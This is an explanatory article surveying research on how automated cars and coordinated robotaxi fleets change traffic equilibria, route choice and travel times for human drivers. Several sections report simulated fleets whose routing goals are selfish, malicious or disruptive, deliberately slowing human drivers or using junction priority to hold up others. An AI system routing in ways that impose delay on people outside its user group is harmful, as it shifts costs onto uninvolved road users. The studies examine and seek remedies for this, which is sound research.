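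The ratio can be higher still if automated cars need less space on some roads and more on others. Lazar and colleagues suggest that automated cars might keep short headways on highways but long ones on neighbourhood streets, to protect pedestrians. Suppose k is 2, human drivers fill the highway and automated cars fill the street, so each type is where it takes up the most room. Both roads might take 60 minutes, and nobody could gain by switching. If the two groups traded places, both roads would take 30 minutes, and again nobody could gain by switching. Both patterns are equilibria, so these drivers only need a way to move from the bad one to the good one, and nobody would have to accept a slower trip to stay there.

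The limits are much weaker for the steep delay curves that traffic engineers normally use. With σ = 4 and k = 2.5, the proven limit is about 84 and an example with mixed asymmetry reaches 39, though neither number is a forecast.

The limits also assume simplified roads, where the two types of car arrive in random order, a queue on one road never spills onto another, and travel time always rises with flow. The last assumption fails in real traffic jams, where few cars get through and everyone waits a long time.

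### When automation makes trips longer

A high price of anarchy does not necessarily mean that anyone is worse off than before. *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State of Traffic Networks?* (Mehr and Horowitz, 2019) compares traffic before and after automated cars replace some human-driven ones, holding the number of trips fixed.

They proved that total delay cannot rise if all drivers share one starting point and one destination and the asymmetry is the same on every road. An automated car then counts as 1/k of a human-driven car everywhere, so automation affects travel times just as removing some of the traffic would. The guarantee no longer holds if either condition is missing.

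Automation can recreate Braess's paradox when it increases capacity more on some roads than on others. Suppose that in the earlier network of 4,000 drivers, the link from A to B takes T/50 minutes when T human-driven cars use it. At equilibrium, 1,000 drivers use the link and every trip takes 70 minutes. If all the cars become automated and can follow each other closely on the link, it takes only T/200 minutes, but the cars need as much space as before on the other roads. At the new equilibrium, 2,500 drivers use the link and every trip takes 77.5 minutes. Mehr and Horowitz found that total delay can rise even when every road gains some capacity, if the gains are uneven enough.

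Their other network has the same asymmetry everywhere but several starting points and destinations. Converted into minutes and cars, it has three roads:

- The road from A to B takes one minute for every 100 human-driven cars on it, or for every 400 automated ones.
- The road from B to C takes one minute for every 100 human-driven cars.
- A direct road from A to C takes 90 minutes, plus one for every 100 human-driven cars.

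There are 1,700 drivers going from A to B, 9,000 from B to C and 2,000 from A to C. Only those going from A to C can choose their route. At first, 100 of them go through B and 1,900 use the direct road, and both routes take 109 minutes.

Then all 1,700 cars going from A to B become automated. If nobody changed routes, their trip would drop from 18 minutes to 5.25, and the route from A to C through B would take 96.25 minutes. That is almost 13 minutes quicker than the direct road, so more drivers going to C switch to the route through B. Traffic settles when 525 of the drivers going to C take that route.

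| Trip | Cars | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, now automated | 1,700 | 18 min | 9.5 min | 8.5 min faster |
| A to C | 2,000 | 109 min | 104.75 min | 4.25 min faster |
| B to C | 9,000 | 91 min | 95.25 min | 4.25 min slower |
| Average | 12,700 | 84.1 min | 85.3 min | 1.2 min slower |

The users of automated cars gain the most. The change makes drivers from B to C lose 38,250 minutes in total, although they neither bought an automated car nor changed their route. The other two groups together gain 22,950 minutes. Mehr and Horowitz point out that the first automated cars might well belong to a high-income neighbourhood, whose residents would then have shorter trips while people elsewhere had longer ones.

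The harm comes from the 425 human drivers who switch routes, since the automated cars have only one possible route. At the new equilibrium, each driver who goes through B delays about 9,500 cars on the road from B to C by 0.6 seconds each, or 95 minutes in total. If all 2,000 drivers going from A to C stayed on the direct road, their trips would take 110 minutes, while trips from A to B would take 4.25 minutes and trips from B to C 90 minutes. Automation lowers the best possible total travel time by 2 percent but raises the total at equilibrium by 1.4 percent.

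In this example, total delay increases during a transition in which some groups have automated cars and others don't. It would still rise by about 1 percent if the asymmetry were smaller and automated cars needed half the space instead of a quarter. If every car on all three roads were automated and needed a quarter of the space, trips from B to C would take 27.5 minutes and every group would be far better off than at the start.

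Mehr and Horowitz also proved that if delays are linear and the asymmetry is the same on every road, total delay can never exceed 4/3 of what it was when all cars had human drivers.

Fixed demand is a strong assumption, since quicker trips usually attract more travellers. The extra travellers would not necessarily leave the people who lose any worse off. If the number of automated trips from A to B doubled, traffic on that road would slow and some drivers going to C would return to the direct road. Trips from B to C would then take 93.8 minutes, down from 95.25 but still above the original 91.

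The comparison also assumes that traffic reaches user equilibrium. That is plausible here because drivers would easily notice a 13-minute gap, especially with a navigation app. Mehr and Horowitz constructed their networks to show that total delay can rise, and they did not estimate how many real networks behave this way. When the asymmetry is uneven, the same traffic can have several equilibria with different total delays, which makes prediction even harder. They concluded that cities would need control and routing strategies to secure the benefits. One option is to route automated cars centrally.

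### The headways that automated cars keep

Automated cars can technically follow each other very closely. The shortest time gap that has proved stable in an experiment is 0.25 seconds, between cars that communicate with each other, according to *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026). Stable means that when one car slows slightly, the cars behind do not slow more and more. Commercial adaptive cruise control, which relies on the car's own sensors, is less stable at short gaps. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) describes tests in which short gap settings made lines of cars unstable and longer ones steadied them.

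Automated cars on public roads stay much further back. Beigi, Li and colleagues fitted a driving model to freeway recordings from Chicago and Washington, using 59 vehicles of each type, in *A Data-Driven Comparison of Car-Following Behaviors of Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, a 2026 study for the US Federal Highway Administration. The preferred gap averaged 1.53 seconds for automated cars, slightly more than the 1.46 for small human-driven vehicles but less than the 1.87 for large ones. Road capacity still rose with the share of automated cars in their simulations, perhaps because automated cars also accelerate and brake a little harder in the fitted model.

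If those gaps are typical, the asymmetry between ordinary and automated cars is below 1.05, far from the 2.5 that Lazar and colleagues had in mind. The limit for affine delays would be about 1.36, close to 4/3. Each automated car would also delay others slightly more than a human-driven car does, rather than less.

Some driving software is more cautious still. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 120 test runs in which Autoware, an open-source driving system, followed another vehicle. Its cruising headway ranged from 5.5 to 9.4 seconds, with a median of 8.5. The upper end of the study's normal range is 2.2 seconds. If every car in a lane kept the median headway, the lane would carry only about 420 cars an hour. These results come from one set of tests of one system, so they are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis.

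Human headways also vary with the car ahead. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews several studies in which people followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. Closer following would recover some capacity, but the models above don't include this effect because human drivers in them keep the same headway behind every car.

The broadest measurements come from *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026), which fitted a driving model to more than 10 million four-second recordings of one vehicle following another. Automated cars kept longer headways than human drivers at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), but shorter ones at 20 and 30 metres per second. In simulations on a circular road, replacing human drivers with automated cars raised the peak flow at the two higher speeds. Once the road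 became congested, however, fully automated traffic had the lowest flow of any mix.

Part of the difference may come from where the cars drove, since many of the high-speed recordings of automated cars come from highways. The data can also misrepresent headways. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) found that a widely available set of recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo contains too few short headways.

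If the pattern holds, automated cars would need less space on fast highways and more on slow streets, which is the mixed asymmetry behind the worst examples of Lazar and colleagues. It would also violate the condition of equal asymmetry under which Mehr and Horowitz could rule out an increase in delay. In both models, each road's asymmetry is fixed, but here it would change with the speed of traffic. A highway that gained capacity from automated cars at full speed would lose that gain when drivers most needed it, as the road filled up and slowed down.

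## A coordinated fleet choosing between two routes

Automated cars can change other people's trips even if they take up the same road space as other cars, because one operator can choose routes for all of them together. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) isolates this effect in a simulation where the connected and autonomous vehicles (CAVs) drive exactly like the human-driven cars and differ only in how their routes are chosen.

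Every day 1,000 drivers cross a river by road A or road B. When q cars use a road, the trip takes

- 5 · [1 + (q/500)²] minutes on A, the short road with less capacity
- 15 · [1 + (q/800)²] minutes on B, the long road with more.

Each driver remembers an estimated travel time for each road. After a trip, she updates the estimate for the road she took to 80 percent of the old estimate plus 20 percent of that day's time, so if she expected 14 minutes and needed 19, she now expects 15. The estimate for the other road stays the same. Drivers also have fixed personal tastes that make each road seem better or worse than it is by some number of minutes, and these tastes vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 minutes per road. On 95 percent of days a driver takes the road that seems better, and on the rest she takes the other one.

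The drivers have 100 days to settle into habits, and the researchers record the next 100. Then a fleet replaces some of the drivers, traffic gets another 100 days to settle, and the researchers record the last 100. They present travel times in charts, but solving their formulas for settled traffic gives approximate times in minutes.

Before the fleet arrives, 664 drivers take A in 13.8 minutes and 336 take B in 17.6, an average of 15.1. The system optimum averages 14.8 minutes, with 597 drivers on A. If drivers cared only about time, 755 would take A and both roads would take 16.4 minutes. The drivers who prefer B even though it is slower therefore reduce everyone else's travel time.

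### Five goals for the fleet

Each day the operator predicts exactly how many human drivers will take each road. It then splits the fleet to minimise a weighted sum of the total travel times of the fleet and the human drivers. The weights define the five goals. A disruptive fleet, for example, accepts up to nine minutes of extra travel of its own for each minute it adds to human trips.

| Goal | Weight on fleet time | Weight on human time | Average minutes with 100 fleet cars | Average minutes with 800 fleet cars |
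|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | Fleet 14.2, humans 15.3 | Fleet 15.0, humans 14.2 |
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | Fleet 18.1, humans 14.6 | Fleet 30.4, humans 7.1 |
| Social | 1 | 1 | Fleet 18.1, humans 14.6 | Fleet 15.1, humans 13.7 |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 | Fleet 14.2, humans 15.3 | Both slower, with swings |
| Disruptive | 1 | −9 | Fleet 14.2, humans 15.3 | Both slower, with swings |

A small selfish fleet shortens its own travel time and lengthens that of human drivers. About 34 of its 100 cars would have used B if humans had driven them, but the operator sends all 100 over A. That slows A, and about 20 human drivers switch to B. The fleet saves 93 minutes a day in total, while the 900 human drivers lose 218. Jamróz and colleagues repeated their main experiment ten times for selected fleet sizes and found the differences statistically significant.

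A selfish operator with 800 cars can't do the same, because its cars would mostly delay one another. It sends about 330 of them over B to keep A moving. Human drivers benefit most, because they are free to use the faster road. The average travel time for everyone falls below 15.1 minutes, but the gap between the two roads widens from 3.8 minutes to 5.8. According to Jamróz and colleagues, human drivers do better than the fleet once the fleet share passes around 25 percent.

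Travel times for the fleet's passengers do not change steadily as the fleet grows. With 500 cars, the formulas give 15.2 minutes for the fleet, slightly longer than before it existed, and 14.8 minutes for the human drivers.

A small social fleet and a small altruistic one behave identically. Both send every car over B, which adds 3 minutes to each of the fleet's trips and saves each human driver about half a minute. As the social fleet grows, it stops adding cars to B once traffic reaches the system optimum, and at 800 cars its passengers travel about as fast as they did before. The altruistic fleet keeps all its cars on B however long the queue gets. Human drivers then cross in 7 minutes, but the average for all 1,000 cars rises to almost 26 minutes, so caring only about other people is a very wasteful goal for a large fleet.

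An observer can't tell a small malicious fleet from a selfish one by its routes, because crowding onto A both serves the fleet's passengers and hurts everyone else. A malicious fleet of 800 cars makes traffic swing between the routes. The operator sends the whole fleet over A, and human drivers gradually leave for B. Once fewer than about 53 percent of them remain on A, sending the fleet over B does more harm, so the operator switches it to B, and the human drivers start to move back to A. At the moment of switching, human trips average 18.5 minutes, while the fleet's trips take 21 minutes on A or 34 on B. The simulated disruptive fleets also caused swings when they were large.

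### Why traffic and tastes matter

In light traffic, a selfish fleet can gain a lot by never taking the slow road. With 250 cars, A takes about 6 minutes and B takes 15, yet about one human driver in six still uses B. A selfish fleet of 50 cars averages 5.9 minutes, compared with 7.4 for all drivers before the fleet was introduced. The remaining human drivers' average rises only slightly, to 7.5. Jamróz and colleagues found that the human drivers' loss grows with the fleet's share.

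In gridlock, the operator can gain little by choosing one road over the other, and its cars wait about as long as everyone else's. With 2,600 cars, the roads take about 46 and 47 minutes, because even people who dislike A or B won't put up with a much longer queue to avoid it.

The variety of human tastes matters for a similar reason. If human choices were completely random, half the drivers would use each road, and A would be more than 10 minutes faster. A selfish fleet of 100 could then cut its average from 15.4 minutes to 11 while human trips hardly changed. If human drivers cared only about time, they would already have filled A until it was as slow as B. A fleet of 100 would gain nothing, because human drivers would respond to its choices by switching roads until the times were equal again. But a fleet of 800 would cut the average from 16.4 minutes to 15.3 for itself and 13.3 for the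 human drivers.

This suggests that navigation apps could protect human drivers from small selfish fleets by giving the drivers better information. Jamróz and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers may be better informed than the simulated ones, who learn only from their own trips.

### An operator that plans ahead

In *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, Jamróz and Kucharski (2025) acknowledge that it is hardly realistic to assume an operator can predict human choices perfectly, but they call the assumption a reasonable approximation where drivers take many days to change their habits. Yesterday's counts of drivers on each route might then be a good enough forecast for today.

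A more important assumption is that the operator looks only one day ahead. The selfish fleet of 500 ends up at 15.2 minutes because each day it makes the best response to that day's human choices, and human drivers then fill the space it leaves on A. If it had copied the old human split, with 66 percent of its cars on A, it would have stayed at 15.1. An operator that foresaw how human drivers would settle would send about 68 percent over A. The formulas then give 15.1 minutes for the fleet, and human drivers take 15.2 minutes instead of 14.8. So the benefit to human drivers from a medium-sized selfish fleet depends on a short-sighted operator. With 800 cars, human drivers keep most of the benefit even if the operator plans ahead, taking 14.4 minutes instead of 14.2. With 100 cars, planning ahead changes nothing.

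A malicious fleet can do harm without daily predictions. Jamróz and Kucharski analyse two identical roads with as many fleet cars as human drivers. An operator that commits to a strategy in advance does the most damage by sending the entire fleet down one road or the other at random, so human drivers never know which road to avoid.

### Learning fleets and more than two routes

Jamróz and colleagues defend the two-road model by arguing that even large cities have bottlenecks, such as river crossings, and that a fleet should find more opportunities in a complicated network. But the fleet would also have much less exact information there.

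*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2024) tested a more complex case in a traffic simulator. It simulated 1,200 drivers on the streets of Csömör, a small town in Hungary, with four combinations of start and destination and three routes for each. After 1,000 simulated days, automated cars replaced 377 of the drivers. These cars had to learn by trial and error which routes earned the best reward. For the first 3,000 days they learned while the human drivers' habits stayed fixed, and then everyone learned for another 2,000.

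The cars shared a type of goal but had no central operator and did not communicate. The goal names also differ from those above. Here, an "altruistic" car tries to cut the average travel time of everyone, including the fleet.

| Goal | What each car tries to do | Automated cars | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Cut its own time | 4.6% faster | 0.7% slower | 1.0% faster |
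| Collaborative | Cut its own time and its group's | 4.3% faster | 0.7% slower | 0.9% faster |
| Competitive | Cut its own time and raise human drivers' | 4.6% faster | 0.8% slower | 0.9% faster |
| Social | Cut its own time and everyone's | 4.2% faster | 0.7% slower | 0.9% faster |
| Altruistic | Cut everyone's time | 23.1% slower | 0.3% faster | 7.1% slower |
| Malicious | Raise human drivers' time | 36.3% slower | 5.4% slower | 15.1% slower |

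In the four cases where cars valued their own time, they gained and human drivers lost, as with the small selfish fleet on two roads. The human losses were tiny, though, since 0.7 percent is a matter of seconds on trips this short, and they were measured over three runs per goal. Human drivers lost time on some trips, while on others they were unaffected or even gained. The average obscures these differences between neighbourhoods, and a model with one start and one destination can't represent them.

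The altruistic cars failed at their task, making total traffic 7.1 percent slower. This is probably because one car barely affects the average for 1,200 drivers, so it is hard to detect whether its choice helped or hurt while hundreds of other cars are also experimenting. The operator in the two-road simulation avoids this problem by calculating the best split directly. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that cars learning routes individually often fail to reach the best solution, even in trivial cases.

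Real junctions also give a hostile fleet more options. The malicious cars in Csömör made unusual use of the longest route between one pair of endpoints. That route has right of way at the junction before the destination, so cars on it can hold up traffic on the other two routes.

### Drivers who can join or leave

A fleet's share of traffic can change, because people can subscribe or go back to driving. In another experiment, Jamróz and colleagues let each driver switch if the expected gain was more than one minute. When drivers compared only travel times, a selfish fleet typically settled at around 20 percent of traffic, a size at which it gains and human drivers lose. The fleet grew larger when not having to drive also counted as a benefit.

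Malicious and disruptive fleets ended up with the largest shares on average. An operator that wants customers may therefore have a commercial reason to slow down everyone else, even without ill will. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, study that incentive directly. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) extends the model to several fleets that compete for drivers every day by offering travel times. The simple switching rule in the 2025 experiment is weak evidence about real customers, and its researchers say switching behaviour is poorly understood.

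### Finding a fleet in traffic counts

A city would need to know what such fleets were doing before it could regulate them. Jamróz and Kucharski ask whether a city could infer this from the total number of cars on each route. Their theory also covers navigation services whose subscribers follow directions exactly.

Suppose the city counts 618 cars on A and 382 on B, and knows that 800 of them belong to a selfish fleet. The counts imply travel times of 12.6 and 18.4 minutes, and one more car would slow each trip by 0.0247 minutes on A or 0.0179 on B. A selfish operator has found its best split when adding a car to either road would cost the fleet the same amount of time. That cost is the car's own trip plus the delay to fleet cars already on the road. If f fleet cars are on A, then

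12.6 + 0.0247 · f = 18.4 + 0.0179 · (800 − f)

which gives an f of about 470. The city can conclude that roughly 470 of the cars on A and 330 of those on B belong to the fleet, although it has not identified a single one.

Jamróz and Kucharski proved that at most one split fits the counts if the operator gives its own time more weight than human drivers' time and extra traffic slows the roads. This covers selfish, malicious and disruptive fleets. The calculation fails for a social fleet because the operator weighs both groups' delays equally, so f drops out of the equation. The counts match the system optimum whichever cars are on which road. The split is also ambiguous for an altruistic fleet. If three roads carry 30, 30 and 40 cars, a fleet of 30 might be all the traffic on either the first road or the second, since it takes whichever road the human drivers left empty.

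A city has less reason to look for fleets that help other drivers, so those gaps may not matter much. A bigger problem is that the city must already know the fleet's size and goal. Human drivers alone could produce any set of counts on a given day, so one day's counts can't prove that a fleet exists. The law might require an operator to disclose its fleet's size, but a malicious operator would be unlikely to disclose its goal. Large daily swings between roads would be suspicious, and Jamróz and Kucharski suggest that operators might avoid random routing for that reason. They leave open how to handle several fleets at once, or an operator that plans over many days.

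## Self-driving cars that learn routes in simulated cities

A fleet operator could calculate its best split of cars between two roads but not across a whole city, because nobody has exact delay formulas for a city. Researchers therefore also study automated cars that learn routes by trial and error, as the cars in Csömör did. A car's reward is usually the negative of its travel time, so shorter trips score higher. This is called multi-agent reinforcement learning when many agents learn at once, each changing the conditions the others face.

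### Ten learners and a yield sign

In 2025 Psarou and colleagues tried the method on a simple problem. Every day, 22 drivers travel to the same destination by one of two routes. The short route ends at a yield sign, where its cars must wait for cars from the slightly longer route. The average trip lasts 53.1 seconds if everyone takes the short route and 65.9 seconds if everyone takes the long one. Both patterns are user equilibria, the slower one because a driver who switched to the short route alone would have to wait at the yield sign while the others went past.

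The human drivers first spend 200 days settling on the short route. Then an automated car, which drives exactly as a human would, replaces one of them. It soon learns to take the short route too, whichever standard learning algorithm it uses.

With ten learning cars, five of the seven algorithms failed. After 8,000 simulated days, their cars were still choosing between the routes almost at random. The other two algorithms found the short route, but only after about 6,000 days. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learning cars.

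These experiments delay human drivers because every car that tries the long route makes cars on the short route wait. Over the 8,100 days after the ten cars arrived, the average human driver lost about 12 hours with the two successful algorithms and 33 to 36 hours with the others. That is 5 or 6 seconds a day with the successful algorithms and around 15 with the others, on a trip of less than a minute.

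When the human drivers had started out on the long route, the learning cars mostly slowed themselves down, because those that took the short route had to yield to everyone else. With one of the failed algorithms, automated trips averaged 82 seconds and human trips 61. Learning explains only part of that gap. In runs where the automated cars copied the old human pattern exactly, their trips still took 69.9 seconds and human trips 62.5, so the ten cars that became automated must already have had slower trips. The failed learning therefore added about 12 seconds to automated trips and cut about 1.5 seconds from human trips.

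A company could avoid most of this harm by training its cars in a simulator first. Psarou and colleagues reply that no simulator reproduces human route choice well enough, so some learning would have to continue on real streets. They may be right about the simulators, but no company would let its cars choose routes at random for 22 years. The experiment gives companies a good reason to avoid training cars this way, but it is weak evidence about what real fleets would do.

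### The same test on real street maps

In *URB*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) built a standard set of tests from 29 real street networks, 28 around Paris and one in Ingolstadt, Germany. They ran four learning algorithms on three of the networks, with 40 percent of cars automated and 6,000 days of training.

None of the algorithms beat human drivers in Ingolstadt or in the French town of Provins. Trips in Ingolstadt averaged 4.21 minutes when all drivers were human, while the automated cars needed 4.55 minutes even with the best algorithm. During training with that algorithm, human trips were about 40 seconds longer than before. In Saint-Arnoult, the smallest network, one algorithm beat the human drivers in two runs out of three, but by at most about 2 seconds.

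In all three places, all four algorithms did worse than a rule that involves no learning and sends each automated car down whichever route would be fastest on empty roads. In Saint-Arnoult and Provins, cars that followed this rule had shorter trips than the human drivers had before. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence about the learning algorithms of 2025 than about whether automated cars can find good routes.

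### Faster cars and slower people in Ingolstadt

By October 2026, simulated self-driving cars were learning routes successfully. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt and 523 in Provins, each with a choice of four routes. They used a different algorithm, trained for 10,000 simulated days, and gave each car an estimate of current travel times based on vehicles that had left earlier.

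Human drivers had 300 days to settle into habits before automated cars replaced some of them. Each automated car took over one person's start, destination and departure time, so the researchers could compare its trips with those of the driver it replaced. They also compared the remaining human drivers' trips before and after the change.

When selfish automated cars made up 40 percent of the cars in Ingolstadt, automated trips took 3.74 percent less time and human trips took 1.66 percent more. The average trip took 0.50 percent less time. Human drivers also lost time at all the other shares of automated cars the researchers tried, in both places.

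If both groups' trips originally averaged 4.21 minutes, these percentages mean that each of the 414 automated cars saves about 9 seconds and each of the 621 human drivers loses about 4. In total, the automated cars save 65 minutes a day and the human drivers lose 43, so the users gain more than the others lose, as in the two-road town.

### A reward that includes other people's delay

The remedy that Psarou and colleagues tested changes what the cars learn to want. A car's reward becomes

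reward = −(own travel time) − β · (delay caused to others)

where β sets how much the delay to others counts. To measure that delay, the researchers simulate the day as it happened, then rerun it without that one car while every other vehicle keeps its route and departure time. They add up how much longer the other vehicles' trips took when the car was there. This is the car's marginal cost, measured directly instead of calculated from a delay curve. It includes delays to other automated cars as well as to people. A toll based on marginal cost has the same purpose, but here the charge exists only in training and nobody pays any money.

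Suppose route A takes a car 240 seconds and delays others by 150 seconds in total, while route B takes 250 seconds and delays others by 20. A selfish car takes route A. With β = 0.1, route A scores −255 and route B scores −252, so the car learns to take route B. Its trip is 10 seconds longer, but it delays others by 130 seconds less. In general, a car with β = 0.1 accepts one extra second of travel if that spares others more than 10 seconds.

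When all the automated cars in Ingolstadt trained with β = 0.1, the human drivers' loss fell from 1.66 percent to 1.06 percent, or from about 4 seconds to a little under 3. The average trip was 0.88 percent shorter than before automation, compared with 0.50 percent shorter when the cars were selfish.

The automated cars' own gain rose from 3.74 percent to 3.79 percent, a difference of about a tenth of a second per trip. Results varied by about 0.7 percentage points between the three repetitions. Psarou and colleagues present the increase as a benefit to the cars, but it is safer to conclude only that the cars lost nothing on average.

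An earlier version of the reward seemed to help the cars much more. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the 22-driver network, where it shortened automated trips from 62–66 seconds to 57–60 and human trips from 64–70 seconds to about 51. But on that network the short route is best for both the car and everyone else, so the extra term in the reward only makes that route easier to learn. The paper also tested ten automated cars among 111 vehicles in Saint-Arnoult, where a car's interests can conflict with everyone else's. Six of the ten cars had shorter trips with the extra term. Together the ten saved 7 seconds, almost all of it on one car's trip, and total travel time for all traffic fell by 5 seconds out of 27,494.

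### Why a higher weight did worse

In theory, β = 1 should produce the shortest total travel time, because each car then counts its full effect on the total, as in Pigou's example.

The simulations showed the opposite. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 in Ingolstadt reduced the human drivers' loss by only another 0.1 percentage points but cut the automated cars' gain by 1.3 points, to about 2.5 percent. The average trip was then about 0.4 percent shorter than before automation, a slightly smaller improvement than with selfish cars. At β = 0.5, human drivers did better still, but the automated cars and traffic as a whole did worse. The same happened in Provins at β = 1.

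The likely reason is that a car can hardly tell how its route affected everyone else while hundreds of other cars are experimenting with theirs. The altruistic cars in Csömör probably failed for the same reason. The more weight a car gives to the delay it causes others, the harder it is to learn which route is better. If this explanation is right, a better learning method might make higher weights useful. With these methods, 0.1 was the best value tested in Ingolstadt.

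### Who would accept such a car?

Psarou and colleagues also gave the new reward to only some of the automated cars and left the rest selfish. To find the most influential cars, they sampled 800,000 combinations of route choices and checked how much total travel time differed, on average, depending on which route each car took. The table gives changes in travel time in Ingolstadt compared with the time before automation, always with 40 percent of vehicles automated and β = 0.1:

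| Automated cars with the new reward | Human drivers | Cars with the new reward | Selfish automated cars | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66% slower | – | 3.74% faster | 0.50% faster |
| 10%, chosen at random | 1.60% slower | 3.45% faster | 3.78% faster | 0.54% faster |
| 10%, most influential | 1.50% slower | 0.18% slower | 4.21% faster | 0.61% faster |
| 40%, most influential | 1.25% slower | 3.30% faster | 4.10% faster | 0.76% faster |
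| 50%, most influential | 1.17% slower | 3.51% faster | 4.05% faster | 0.81% faster |
| All | 1.06% slower | 3.79% faster | – | 0.88% faster |

When only the most influential 10 percent of cars have the new reward, they gain nothing from automation, while the selfish cars gain 4.21 percent. Owners of the cars with the new reward would have reason to feel cheated. But the gap of more than 4 points may overstate how much the reward disadvantages them, because it compares different cars, and those on busy routes may have had less to gain in the first place.

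The 10 percent of cars chosen at random to have the new reward are a fairer test. They gained 0.33 points less than the selfish cars, or less than a second per trip, which is smaller than the variation between repetitions. An average car therefore seems to give up very little. The cars whose routes matter most to other people probably give up more, but the experiment can't show how much without knowing what the same cars gain when they are selfish.

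In every mixed group, the selfish cars gained more than the others. A buyer who could choose between the two settings would do best to pick the selfish one, and would prefer that other people didn't. One buyer's choice also makes almost no difference to the human drivers, so even a generous buyer might see little point in choosing the other setting.

A company that runs the whole fleet, however, could adopt the new reward without slowing its customers on average, because the average gain for all automated cars stays between 3.74 and 3.79 percent in every row of the table. It could offer lower fares to the few customers whose trips become slower. But the company would gain nothing from the extra computing, so a city might have to require the new reward. Psarou, Akman and colleagues argue in *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial* that city authorities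 should work with machine-learning researchers to monitor and evaluate the routing algorithms that car companies propose.

The reward takes a lot of computing because each training day must be rerun once without each automated car. With 414 of these cars and 10,000 training days, that makes 4.14 million simulated days for a network of about a thousand vehicles. Limiting the reward to the most influential 40 percent of the automated cars cuts this to about 2.5 million, including the 800,000 samples needed to identify them, and keeps about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers. A city with ten times as many automated cars would need ten times as many reruns, and each would take longer. Nobody can rerun a real day without one of its cars, so the reward can only be as accurate as the simulator.

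### Human drivers who cannot react

In the Ingolstadt and Provins simulations, human drivers stop changing their habits after day 300. Real drivers would notice slower trips and try other routes, which might reduce their losses but might also make traffic worse. In the 22-driver test, Psarou and colleagues ran a version in which human drivers had a 10 percent chance of taking the other route. With the two successful algorithms, the average trip for all traffic took 70 to 72 seconds, compared with 54 to 57 when human habits were fixed. The switching rule was crude, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

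Human drivers' reactions can also undo the benefit of automated cars that count other people's delay. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) analyses traffic in which automated cars count the full delay they cause (β = 1) and human drivers remain selfish. It derives conditions under which adding such cars shortens, lengthens or does not change total travel time.

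The two-road town shows how total travel time can stay unchanged. At equilibrium, 400 cars use the highway, 600 use the back street, and both roads take 30 minutes. If 50 automated cars moved from the back street to the highway, total travel time would fall by 250 minutes. But the back street would then be quicker, so 50 selfish drivers would leave the highway and take their places.

The total gets longer after two changes to the earlier three-road network, where automation slowed drivers from B to C. First, automated cars need as much space as any others, so the road from A to B takes one minute per 100 cars of either type. The other two roads are as before. Second, there is a detour from A to B that always takes 20 minutes. Selfish drivers ignore it because the main road takes 18.

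Suppose all 1,700 cars going from A to B are automated and count the full delay they cause. On the main road, which carries 1,800 cars, each of them spends 18 minutes and delays the others by another 18. The detour costs only 20 in total, so cars move to it until the main road carries 1,000 and its full cost is also 20. What happens next depends on the human drivers:

| Trip | Cars | Before | Human routes fixed | Human drivers react |
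|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, automated | 1,700 | 18 min | 14.7 min | 17.1 min |
| A to C | 2,000 | 109 min | 108.6 min | 105 min |
| B to C | 9,000 | 91 min | 91 min | 95 min |
| Average | 12,700 | 84.1 min | 83.6 min | 86.1 min |

When 800 automated cars take the detour, the average trip gets shorter if human drivers keep their routes. If human drivers can react, more of those going to C take the emptier road from A to B. The number who drive through B rises from 100 to 500, and each one slows the 9,000 drivers on the crowded road from B to C. The automated cars have no reason to return, because the detour is still the right choice by their own measure. Yi and Wei found that putting one central planner in charge of the automated cars leads to the same equilibrium, as long as delay curves are convex (they never get flatter as traffic grows).

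These numbers show only that the harm is possible. They can't explain why higher values of β failed in Ingolstadt, because human drivers there had no chance to react. But they mean that the benefit at β = 0.1 could shrink or disappear on real streets, and a convincing test would have to let the human drivers keep learning.

### When some people learn faster than others

Drivers with fixed habits are the slowest possible learners. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) studies a less extreme case, in which everyone learns but some people learn faster. Its simulated commuters update their travel-time estimates much as the drivers at the river crossing did. Their learning rate is the weight they give to the latest trip.

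The researchers kept the average learning rate at 0.2 and made one group learn up to five times as fast as the other, with rates of 0.33 and 0.07 at the extreme. Suppose a new route takes 20 minutes but everyone expects 30. With a simple version of the update rule, a fast learner's estimate drops below 25 minutes after 2 trips on the route, while a slow learner's takes 11. Until the slow learners catch up, the new route is used mostly by fast learners.

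To measure waste during this period, Michailidis and colleagues define the price of learning as the expected total travel cost under people's current habits, divided by the total at the system optimum. Unlike the price of anarchy, it applies at any moment, including before traffic has settled.

The paper's first network is a version of Braess's paradox with two starting points and 100 commuters at each. The paper reports that a new link raises the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400, while the best possible total stays at 300. When both groups learned at the same speed, the total settled between those two values and neither group had a lasting advantage. When one group learned faster, its trips became and stayed shorter than the other group's. The price of learning was about the same in both cases, so a city that looked only at the total would miss the inequality. However, the delay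 formulas printed in the paper give a total of 400 with or without the link, so these results need checking.

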